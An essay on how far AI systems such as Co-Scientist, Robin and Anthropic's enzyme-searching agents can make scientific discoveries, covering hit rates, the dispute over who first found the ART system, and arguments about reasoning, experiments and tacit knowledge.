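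In one project, Co-Scientist selected 30 possible drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists narrowed the list, and laboratory researchers tested five drugs, three of which showed some activity. The result reflects the specialists' choices as well as the system's, and Stuff notes that nobody compared the system's predictions with those of programs built specifically to find new uses for drugs.

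A promising compound may work only in some cases. Thakur describes tests of KIRA6, another of the system's proposals, on four lines of leukaemia cells. KIRA6 was most active against one line and less active against at least two others. A separate study tested drugs for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, on small three-dimensional clusters of human liver cells. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that affect gene regulation, and two of them significantly reduced signs of scarring. Neither study shows that a drug would help patients.

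Google's best-known example involved José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London, who study stretches of bacterial DNA that spread between cells in virus-like particles. This DNA carries instructions for a protein shell but not for the tail the particle needs to enter a new cell. A virus's tail fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that almost identical stretches turned up in very different species. The researchers had found by experiment that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, but they had not yet published this. In early 2025, they announced that Co-Scientist had ranked the same explanation first after about two days.

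Critics pointed out that the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA use virus tails to spread, and that Co-Scientist had access to it. The system therefore had much less to work out than early headlines suggested. Penadés agreed that the parts of the answer were already in print, but said the system had put them together. That is still the kind of step Swanson looked for, and the group's own experiments supported the conclusion. But this was a single question chosen by people who already knew the answer, so the result is little evidence of how often the system is right.

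### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest what to do next. Its developers tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina. After searching the literature, Robin proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina take up and break down debris, a process called phagocytosis.

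Robin proposed 30 drugs, and researchers selected the top five for the first tests. It also suggested how to run the experiments, though the scientists overrode several suggestions. According to Thakur, Robin then recommended studying cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that blocks enzymes called ROCK, to see which genes had become more or less active. ABCA1, one of the genes that had become more active, helps move fats out of cells, which suggested how the compound might work but did not prove it.

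Robin later proposed two more drugs, ripasudil and KL001, which became its most promising candidates. They came after several rounds of proposals and tests, so they shouldn't be counted as two successes out of five. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, also blocks ROCK enzymes, so it was a fairly natural choice once the laboratory had results for another ROCK blocker. Robin started from the literature, but new measurements helped it get to ripasudil.

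Stuff reports that the literature-searching agents in Robin, an AI system, did better than general-purpose language models. The system's data-analysis agent was weaker on questions about statistics and biological data and relied heavily on prompts written by people.

### How good are these hit rates?

Three of Co-Scientist's five leukaemia candidates passed the test. Drugs that experts have picked from a list should pass far more often than chemicals that drug companies screen without choosing them for a particular disease, of which usually 1% or fewer are active. If each of the five drugs had a 1% chance of passing, three or more would succeed only about once in 100,000 tries, but if one in five expert-picked drugs would pass anyway, this would happen about 6% of the time. With only five drugs tested, the results fit a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

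The rate also depends heavily on what counts as a hit. In the study by Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 12 of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's new pairs were toxic to the cancer cells at some dose. Without the highest dose, only six were toxic to the cancer cells, and eight were toxic to the non-cancerous cells. The same results could therefore give a hit rate of 67% or 33%, or a much lower one if a hit had to spare healthy cells.

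GPT-4's hit rate is especially hard to judge because the researchers did not test random pairs of similar drugs. Three of its 12 pairs beat the controls, but random pairs might have done as well. A fair test would compare the model's choices with pairs chosen by specialists, by an older program and at random, using the same cells and doses.

Protein design, where the aim is to make a protein that attaches to a chosen target, offers a closer comparison. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models had hit rates (the share of designs that worked) above 20% across 15 targets. The rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so the average is a poor guide to any new one. *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, an eWeek article based on the company's account, reports that 40% of one model's designs for a target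 called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of those entered by people in an earlier competition.

This comparison is limited because the model may have benefited from information that became available after the competition, and the human entrants may have varied widely in skill. Anthropic also deliberately chose many well-studied targets, which makes comparison easier but does not show how well the method would work on neglected ones. A successful design also shows less than a successful drug proposal would, since a protein can attach to its target without helping a patient.

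*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal" in AI-driven research. Biological tests, unlike proof checks, are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, so researchers test a handful of proposals and learn little about an AI system's overall accuracy.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

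On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Its agents had searched stored genetic sequences for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of what cells normally do. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have turned some into laboratory tools.

Researchers usually search such data with programs that look for features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this misses anomalies nobody thought to specify. Experts can catch these anomalies by looking at the sequences, but there are far too many sequences to read. The Anthropic team wanted to know whether language models could do some of that reading.

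Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how the team gave Claude Mythos 5 a research brief and five examples of reverse transcriptases. The search database contained 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions.

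The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases. They then scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, whose genes lie near the enzymes' genes, and sent 19 reports to the scientists. News reports often said that 950 agents had narrowed 3,500 enzymes down to 20, mistaking the partner families for enzymes.

One agent was reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme's gene when it noted a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, it then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar and looked for earlier papers before reporting the pattern to the scientists. The pattern came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeated stretch of DNA.

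The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. In CRISPR, bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between short repeats. They make RNA copies of the fragments, which guide an enzyme to cut matching DNA. But ART lacks the cas genes that sit near CRISPR arrays, and it may work differently despite the similar layout.

People decided to test this candidate in the laboratory, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz. They found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. The agents had also found published data from an earlier experiment on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, in which these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. The people who collected that data recorded the RNAs but apparently did not identify the repeats as part of a system.

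The evidence supports the claim that the repeats exist and produce RNA. It does not show whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the phage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless wrote that the company suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Scripps News reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

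Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) is more careful than Amodei's post and states that the system's function is still unknown. Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the preprint, said that the link between the repeats and the enzymes "merits further investigation", according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. That is a reasonable case for more experiments, whether or not ART ever becomes a gene-editing tool.

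### Who found it first?

Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system: a reverse transcriptase in a jumbo phage called MarsHill and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. Anthropic accepts that researchers already knew about the enzyme, but says that recognising the repeats and the partner gene as belonging to one system was new.

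Days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues already knew about the enzymes and their associated RNA genes. According to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he came across the enzymes, which his group nicknamed "jumbotrons", in 2022 while searching for new reverse transcriptases. The group identified the RNA genes more than a year before the announcement, partly by analysing the same published phage data, but had not yet published its work.

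There is good evidence that Mestre had been studying these systems for years. *New York Times* reporters reviewed messages, figures and other records of his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about the systems. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers some of the enzymes. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so the filing may also have made the enzymes public, though not necessarily the repeats.

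It is much less clear whether his work influenced Claude's search. Mestre had used Claude for about three years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on jumbotrons. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. He doubted that agents could have found such rare systems so quickly, because the systems' RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequences. But in an email to CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, he wrote that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the company's scientists had guided the search more than they admitted.

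In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he went further and suggested, without offering proof, that the scientists might have known about the sequences and steered Claude towards them with prepared data. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that the preprint's lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing. Yoon's background makes expert guidance plausible, but it does not show that he knew about the repeats.

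Anthropic denied using Mestre's conversations. It said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. The last statement is compatible with Mestre's claim, since his group had not published its results. Outsiders cannot easily check the statement about training.

An independent rediscovery is plausible because the sequences were in databases that other researchers could search, and Mestre himself had found the enzymes while looking for new reverse transcriptases. Yoon and colleagues also say that the session transcripts show an agent recognising the repeats directly from the DNA. But the transcripts cannot rule out that something learned in training made the agent look more closely at this enzyme. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic had not described its exact prompts. Publishing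 them would help show how much guidance the scientists gave.

Mestre has started moving his projects to other models. Finkelstein said that groups often reach the same result independently, but that many scientists may now hesitate to give unpublished work to these tools. If they do, the tools will be less useful for the kind of work Mestre was doing, whether or not his suspicion is right.

### The dispute over "discovery"

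Some biologists objected to Anthropic's wording even apart from Mestre's claim. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Critics also disliked AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes, since new knowledge usually comes from many people using a growing set of tools.

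Gustavo Sudre, who studies AI and brain imaging at King's College London, said the agents' work marked a real change because scientists usually tell a program how to analyse a dataset, whereas these agents were given a broad goal and determined what was interesting. But he said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Finkelstein thought AI was better suited to finding rare items in large amounts of information than to making imaginative breakthroughs.

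The two sides disagree partly because they count different achievements as discoveries. On Duede and Friedman's account, noticing something that existing knowledge cannot explain may be enough, as it was for Bell Burnell. Like her, the agent followed up on what it had noticed, counting the repeats and checking them against other data. For biologists who expect a discovery to explain what a system does, the work on ART has barely begun. If Mestre's dates are right, however, Claude was not the first to notice the repeats.

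### A new reaction from a robotic laboratory

In November 2026 Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one reported a project in which AI systems chose a research direction in chemistry and planned the experiments. According to Inc. Russia, the companies combined the model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a specialised system that controls Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. The work took 31 days.

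The systems chose to develop a way of joining carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from between them:

C–N–C → C–C

Drug makers often need to form bonds between carbon atoms, which can take several separate steps. The proposed method combined the steps in one vessel. In 30 minutes, the AI planned 384 reactions, and the robots carried them out.

Most of the reactions did not give the desired result. The company's chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the AI systems change the conditions. The project eventually produced 52 different compounds, about 14% of 384. This is not the success rate of the original plan, because the chemists had helped change the conditions before the final count.

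Thirty-nine of the 52 compounds had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. Chemists may still have made them before, since the catalogues list only what companies sell. The method may be valuable even for compounds that people already know how to make, because one of its ingredients costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative. Nobody has yet shown that the method works well on an industrial scale.

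## When is a new experiment indispensable?

Google DeepMind and Molecule.one needed a laboratory to find out which of their 384 planned reactions worked, because no published work contained the answer. But people have sometimes developed major theories from facts already available. Einstein's theory of gravity and Darwin's theory of evolution are the usual examples, and writers on AI have used both to argue about what a machine could work out by reading.

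### Three kinds of inference

Deduction applies a known rule to a case. For example, someone who knows that a hallway smells of bread whenever a certain neighbour bakes, and that she is baking today, can conclude that the hallway will smell of bread.

Someone might notice that the hallway smells of bread on 20 days when the neighbour bakes and conclude that her baking always causes the smell. This is induction, or inferring a rule from repeated cases. The next baking day could be an exception. Abduction is inferring an explanation for a surprising fact. A visitor who smells bread in the hallway, for example, guesses that the neighbour is baking. The guess could be wrong, since someone may have just carried a warm loaf upstairs.

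The visitor only has to choose among familiar explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy accepts that language models can do this but doubts they can invent an explanation nobody has yet put into words.

### Einstein's jump

In a 1952 letter to Maurice Solovine, Einstein wrote that scientists make discoveries by jumping intuitively from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and then deducing consequences to compare with experience. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction but cannot make this jump. His test case is general relativity, which Einstein developed between 1907 and 1915.

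Zahavy first argues that Einstein had almost no anomalous data to work from. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little error to reduce, and it might also have explained the drift by adding a planet.

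Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms, and traces them instead to imagined physical experience. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box in empty space, pulled upward at a steadily increasing speed. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates towards them all at the same rate, so they seem to fall just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that nobody inside a small box can tell acceleration from gravity, an idea physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks a language model cannot arrive at this principle as Einstein did because it has never felt anything fall, though he grants that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity.

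### Was there really no data?

Einstein had more to go on than a count of prediction errors suggests. In Newton's theory, a falling body accelerates at

a = (m_g / m_i) × g

where m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on the body, m_i measures how hard the body is to accelerate, and g is the strength of gravity at that place. All bodies fall alike only if m_g and m_i are always equal. Loránd Eötvös had found them equal to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be. The equality caused no prediction errors, yet it was a surprising fact of the kind that abduction starts from.

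Existing theories also contradicted each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Zahavy accepts that a model searching the literature for contradictions could have found a similar one between the constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time.

Mercury's orbit also eventually helped test Einstein's theory of gravity. His draft theory of 1913 gave the wrong orbit, and his new equations of November 1915 gave the right one. By then astronomers had known about the anomaly in the orbit for more than 50 years.

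The lack of anomalous data therefore counts in favour of discovery without experiment. It is a problem only for a program that learns solely by reducing prediction errors. A program that also looks for unexplained coincidences and contradictions would have had some to investigate.

### Could reasoning have reached the axioms?

One theory can derive what another assumes. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports a public reply to Zahavy from a writer named Zheng-Xin, who pointed out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle called the graviton carries gravity, and proceeded largely by deduction. Nobody could have taken this route in 1915, because quantum field theory did not exist, but it shows that the equations can be reached without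 imagining a fall, as Einstein did.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) sets out a sceptical case based on special relativity. On this view, language models recombine what they have learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon the ideas of his time. But he kept a good deal. Physicists already had a formula for the time t′ in a frame of reference moving at speed v:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

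Here t and x are the time and position of an event for an observer at rest, and c is the speed of light. For a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light, the formula gives 8 hours for every 10 that pass for the observer. Zahavy notes that earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré treated t′ as a fictitious time. Einstein took it to be the time a moving clock really shows. He gave up the idea that time is the same for everyone, which let him keep both the formula and the experimental results.

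Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, break Einstein's path to the relativity of time into formal rules and turn it into a task for a program that combines them. This suggests that a machine can represent the steps of his discovery. However, Aguilar and Aguirre already knew the result when they wrote the rules, and choosing the right steps without that knowledge may be the hard part.

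A direct test would avoid this problem. According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it produces general relativity. This would be difficult to do fairly. A few later sentences in the training text could reveal the answer, and a failure might only mean that too little text survives from before 1911 to train a capable model.

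### Does the leap need a body?

Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample to Zahavy's claim about physical experience. In the 1890s Planck was trying to explain how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. Classical physics gave every frequency the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Since there is no highest frequency, the total was infinite. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter can exchange energy with light only in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average then becomes

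hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

At a frequency where hν is 10 times kT, the average energy per mode is only about 1/2,200 of the classical value, so the total energy stays finite. Planck called quantizing energy "an act of desperation", and no bodily sensation seems to have suggested it.

Planck is a good example of why discovery may not require a body, but his case does little to show that it can happen without data. Balani and Panda say no dataset pointed to his idea, but by their own account he had spent years trying to derive the spectrum, and his formula matched existing observations.

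Balani and Panda think models lack physical consequences for being wrong, which would force them to give up a failing rule. They cite tests in which a model's uncertainty hardly changed as problems got harder, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This shows that the model could not tell when it was likely to be wrong, but not that only physical consequences could fix that. A person or program that checks the model's answers could also force it to revise them. Balani and Panda also cite a test by Sun and Saparov in which models had to find the simplest correct explanation for a set of facts. The models did fairly well in simple imaginary worlds and much worse in complicated ones.

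Farmer (2026) argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* that one kind of abduction, "identity abduction", needs no body. It consists of proposing that two apparently different structures are the same and stating exactly which parts correspond. In Farmer's example, a model used a diagram from research on the lasting effects of gravitational waves to propose that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. Farmer accepts that a single case doesn't show how often models succeed, but it is enough to challenge a claim that they never can. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle may itself be an identity abduction, because it treats two apparently different quantities as one.

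### Are thought experiments more than arguments?

Philosophers have long disagreed about how imagining a physicist in a box can teach anyone about nature. Norton (2002), in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism*, argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. They draw on what people already know, sometimes without saying so, and can establish no more than an argument could. The case of the accelerating box can be written as an argument:

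1. In an accelerating box in empty space, all released objects approach the floor with the same acceleration.
2. On Earth, all objects fall with the same acceleration.
3. The physicist therefore cannot tell the two situations apart by dropping things.
4. Probably no other experiment inside the box can tell them apart either.

The second premise is a measured fact, and the fourth step is a bold generalisation from the third. None of them depends on anyone having feelings.

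Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, disagrees and holds that some thought experiments give knowledge that does not come from observation. His first example is Galileo's thought experiment against the idea that heavier things fall faster. If they do, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together weigh more and so should fall faster than the heavy stone alone. These cannot both be true, so it seems that all bodies must fall at the same speed.

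However, Galileo's conclusion also depends on the premise that nothing besides weight affects how fast things fall. This is false in air, as a feather shows. We need observation to know when the premise holds, which supports Norton's view. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) objects that by Norton's own standards, a thought experiment's logical form never really justifies its conclusion. That is a fair point about logical form, but Einstein's argument also had strong evidence for its second premise.

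Neither philosopher's view helps Zahavy much. If Norton is right, a program given the premises could make the same argument. If Brown is right, the extra knowledge does not come from the senses, so a body would not supply it. Zahavy could reply that Norton explains why Einstein's conclusion was reasonable, not how he thought of it, and imagining a fall may well have helped him think of it. But other people or programs might reach the same idea differently.

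The box also shows that a thought experiment can correctly predict an effect but mislead about its size. If the box accelerates upward, a beam of light crossing it lands slightly lower on the far wall, so gravity should bend light too. In 1911 Einstein calculated from this that starlight passing the Sun would bend by about 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). His finished theory, which also includes the curvature of space, gave about 1.7, roughly twice as much. Measurements during the 1919 solar eclipse favoured the larger value.

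Zahavy's remedy is also computational. He suggests that AI systems intervene in simulated worlds, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable. Even if he is right about language models, such a system might make the jump without a new measurement. But a simulation built on Newton's laws could not show how much starlight actually bends, because its answer would come from the theory being tested.

### Could Darwin have stayed at home?

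*Do It Like Darwin*, an online essay written partly in reply to Zahavy, argues that anyone could have assembled the theory of natural selection from published work. Charles Lyell's geology suggested that the Earth was very old and that small changes could add up to mountains and valleys. Breeders had shown that animals and plants vary, pass on their traits and change greatly when people choose which ones reproduce. Thomas Malthus had argued that populations tend to outgrow their food. If more animals are born than can survive, and some have inherited traits that help them, those traits should spread even without a breeder.

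A modern calculation shows why Lyell's long timescale mattered. Suppose one animal in 1,000 has a trait that lets it leave 1% more offspring than the others, and the offspring inherit the trait intact. The trait would reach half the population after

ln(999) / ln(1.01) ≈ 694 generations

For a species that breeds once a year, this is too slow for a naturalist to notice but very fast on a geological scale.

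A reader of the essay objected that Darwin had collected much of his evidence himself on the voyage of HMS Beagle, including specimens of Galápagos finches. The author replied that Darwin had worked out the theory by 1838 and could have done so without the voyage. The author also claimed that Darwin had not gathered geological evidence, but withdrew this when the reader pointed out that geology had been one of Darwin's main interests on the voyage.

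The same reader raised the problem of hindsight. People who know the answer can easily pick out Lyell, Malthus and the pigeon breeders, but a reader in 1838 would also have had many irrelevant or mistaken books, and the evidence might have fitted some other theory better. Alfred Russel Wallace, who thought of natural selection independently, had also read Malthus, but the idea came to him only after years of collecting animals in the tropics. Neither man's case shows that reading alone would have been enough. The narrower claim that no experiment was logically necessary to form the hypothesis is more convincing.

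Darwin's hypothesis of natural selection was hard to support because he could not explain inheritance. Many people thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. If so, a new trait in one animal would be half as strong in its offspring and a quarter as strong in the next generation. After 10 generations, less than a thousandth of it would remain, leaving little for selection to act on. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas later showed that parents pass on separate factors that don't blend, which nobody could have worked out from reading Lyell and Malthus.

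An experiment becomes indispensable when the remaining hypotheses differ only in their predictions about something nobody has recorded, as was once true of the bending of starlight and the offspring of Mendel's peas. Until then, reading can still make one hypothesis more likely than the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) classes discoveries as claims that the data make more plausible than noise but don't prove true or false. A model that proposes such claims will also propose false ones.

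### Thinkism

Even where experiments are indispensable, much faster thinking might help researchers finish them sooner. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected the more extreme versions of this idea in his 2008 Technium essay *Thinkism*. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticized a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins by email and has working nanotechnology within days.

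Kelly argues that nobody could learn how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them. Researchers would need many experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years to give results. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers have to check them against real cells, which still take as long to give results. Kelly also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

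Kelly goes too far in saying that the physicists would learn nothing. Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit used observations that were decades old. AlphaFold has done a large part of the protein-folding step by learning from structures researchers had already measured. But measuring them took decades of laboratory work, and predicting a protein's shape has not led to nanotechnology within days. Kelly agrees that AI will speed up science. His stronger claim is that results will still have to wait for the physical world.

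Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that a more intelligent researcher may need less data. In one study he cites, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. They used the pixels to choose among familiar faces, and could not have used them to draw a stranger's face.

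He is more persuasive about experiments. Researchers can make them faster, learn more from each one, run many at once and choose better ones. He describes a laboratory machine that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He also suggests that a superior intelligence might learn from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand.

Reasoning can sometimes reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one could take more than a thousand tests. Instead, researchers could give each compound a different ten-digit label made of zeros and ones. They would mix together all the compounds with a 1 in the first position, do the same for each of the other positions, and test the ten mixtures, all at once if they wished. If a mixture kills the bacterium, the effective compound has a 1 in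 that position; otherwise it has a 0. The ten results together identify the compound. The method fails if compounds interfere with one another or if several of them work, so researchers must already know something about the problem to use it.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, takes a position between Kelly's and the scenario Kelly attacked. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and asks what would still hold them back. His list has five items:

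- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments cannot begin until an earlier one has finished.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. If small errors double every day, measuring ten times as precisely extends a forecast by only about 3.3 days.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the need to avoid harm.
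- Physical laws set limits that no intelligence can change.

Amodei guesses that such AI could still fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He says that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that many came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

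Part of the delay, however, came from the need for experiments. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and colleagues compared CRISPR sequences with databases and proposed that the sequences help defend bacteria against viruses. Other researchers confirmed this by experiment in 2007, and turning the system into an editing tool took further laboratory work. A faster reader might have made Mojica's comparison sooner, but would still have had to wait for the experiments.

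Amodei, whose company sells AI models, thinks it very unlikely that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because researchers would have to repeat some experiments several times and each would take a minimum amount of time. He describes his estimates as guesses.

### How much faster?

Simple arithmetic shows how much this waiting matters. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on experiments, and suppose AI makes the rest s times as fast. The project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

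1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If experiments take 60% of a project's time (f = 0.6) and reasoning becomes 100 times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.66, so a project of 100 months would still take just over 60. Even instant reasoning would raise the factor only to 1.67. A tenfold speed-up like Amodei's, with reasoning 100 times as fast, is possible only if experiments take no more than about 9% of the original time.

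AI can get closer to this by reducing the time spent on experiments. In the formula, the first f then becomes the experiment time that remains, as a share of the original project. Suppose the 60 months consist of 20 experiments that take three months each, one after another. Better choices might cut the number needed to 10. Simulations might replace four of those, and the laboratory might run the last six in pairs. The improvements add up as follows:

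| Changes so far | Months of experiments | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 100 times as fast | 60 | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Better choice of experiments | 30 | 30.4 | 3.3 |
| Simulation of some experiments | 18 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| Remaining experiments in pairs | 9 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

These numbers are illustrative, and each step depends on conditions that may not hold. Choosing better experiments requires a model that can predict which ones will be informative. A simulation can replace an experiment only if researchers have already checked it on similar cases. This partly answers Kelly, because researchers can reuse a checked simulation many times, but they would have to check it again for a new kind of case. Experiments can run in parallel only if none depends on another's result. Robotic laboratories can shorten the cycle from one experiment to the next, as *The Socratic PAUSE*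 (2026) describes, but they cannot make cells grow faster.

The value of f also varies between fields. It is close to zero in pure mathematics, so faster reasoning speeds up nearly all the work except the time people need to understand the results. In medicine it can be very high. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics support this. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. That is about 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2, but only 25 for an effect of 0.8. A more effective drug could therefore be tested in a much smaller trial, which would recruit faster.

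Even a small trial may have to last a long time. If a drug against ageing takes ten years to show an effect on survival, neither more laboratories nor faster reasoning will produce that result in one year. Amodei hopes that researchers will find measurable signs of ageing that respond to treatment sooner. Researchers would still have to follow people long enough to learn whether those signs predict lifespan, although existing health records might provide part of the answer.

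## What do scientists know that their papers leave out?

A robotic laboratory can speed up an experiment only if a person or program knows how to carry it out. Researchers who follow a paper's methods section sometimes fail to get the published result, because the paper leaves out part of what the first team knew. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people have not written down, or cannot. The more science depends on tacit knowledge, the less an AI system can learn from papers alone.

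The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to say how he kept his balance. Physics can say roughly how. A rider who leans to one side stays up by steering that way, in a curve of radius

r = v² / (g × tan θ)

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Few cyclists know this formula, and it is no help to a beginner, who would hit the ground before finishing the calculation.

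Polanyi argued that we rely on some of our knowledge while attending to something else, and that this knowledge loses its meaning when we concentrate on it. A pianist who starts watching her fingers, for example, may lose the tune. He later summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to the online article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, this led him to study how people discover theories rather than how they test them. If he was right, tacit knowledge matters for having ideas as well as for laboratory work.

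### Seven laboratories and a laser

The best-known evidence comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser. Earlier gas lasers had worked only at low pressure, because at higher pressures the electric current tends to collapse into a spark. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure by sending current across the gas in pulses too short for a spark to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built a simple version before could build another in a few days.

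*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to in the summer of 1971. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In his later book *Changing Order*, quoted on a course page titled *Collins*, he adds that nobody succeeded when their only help came from a middleman who had never built one. Even long contact with a successful builder sometimes wasn't enough.

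In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the instructions lacked. A circuit diagram showed a wire between the laser's top electrode and a large capacitor, which stores electric charge. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. A longer wire has more inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current, and the laser needed a very rapid pulse. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

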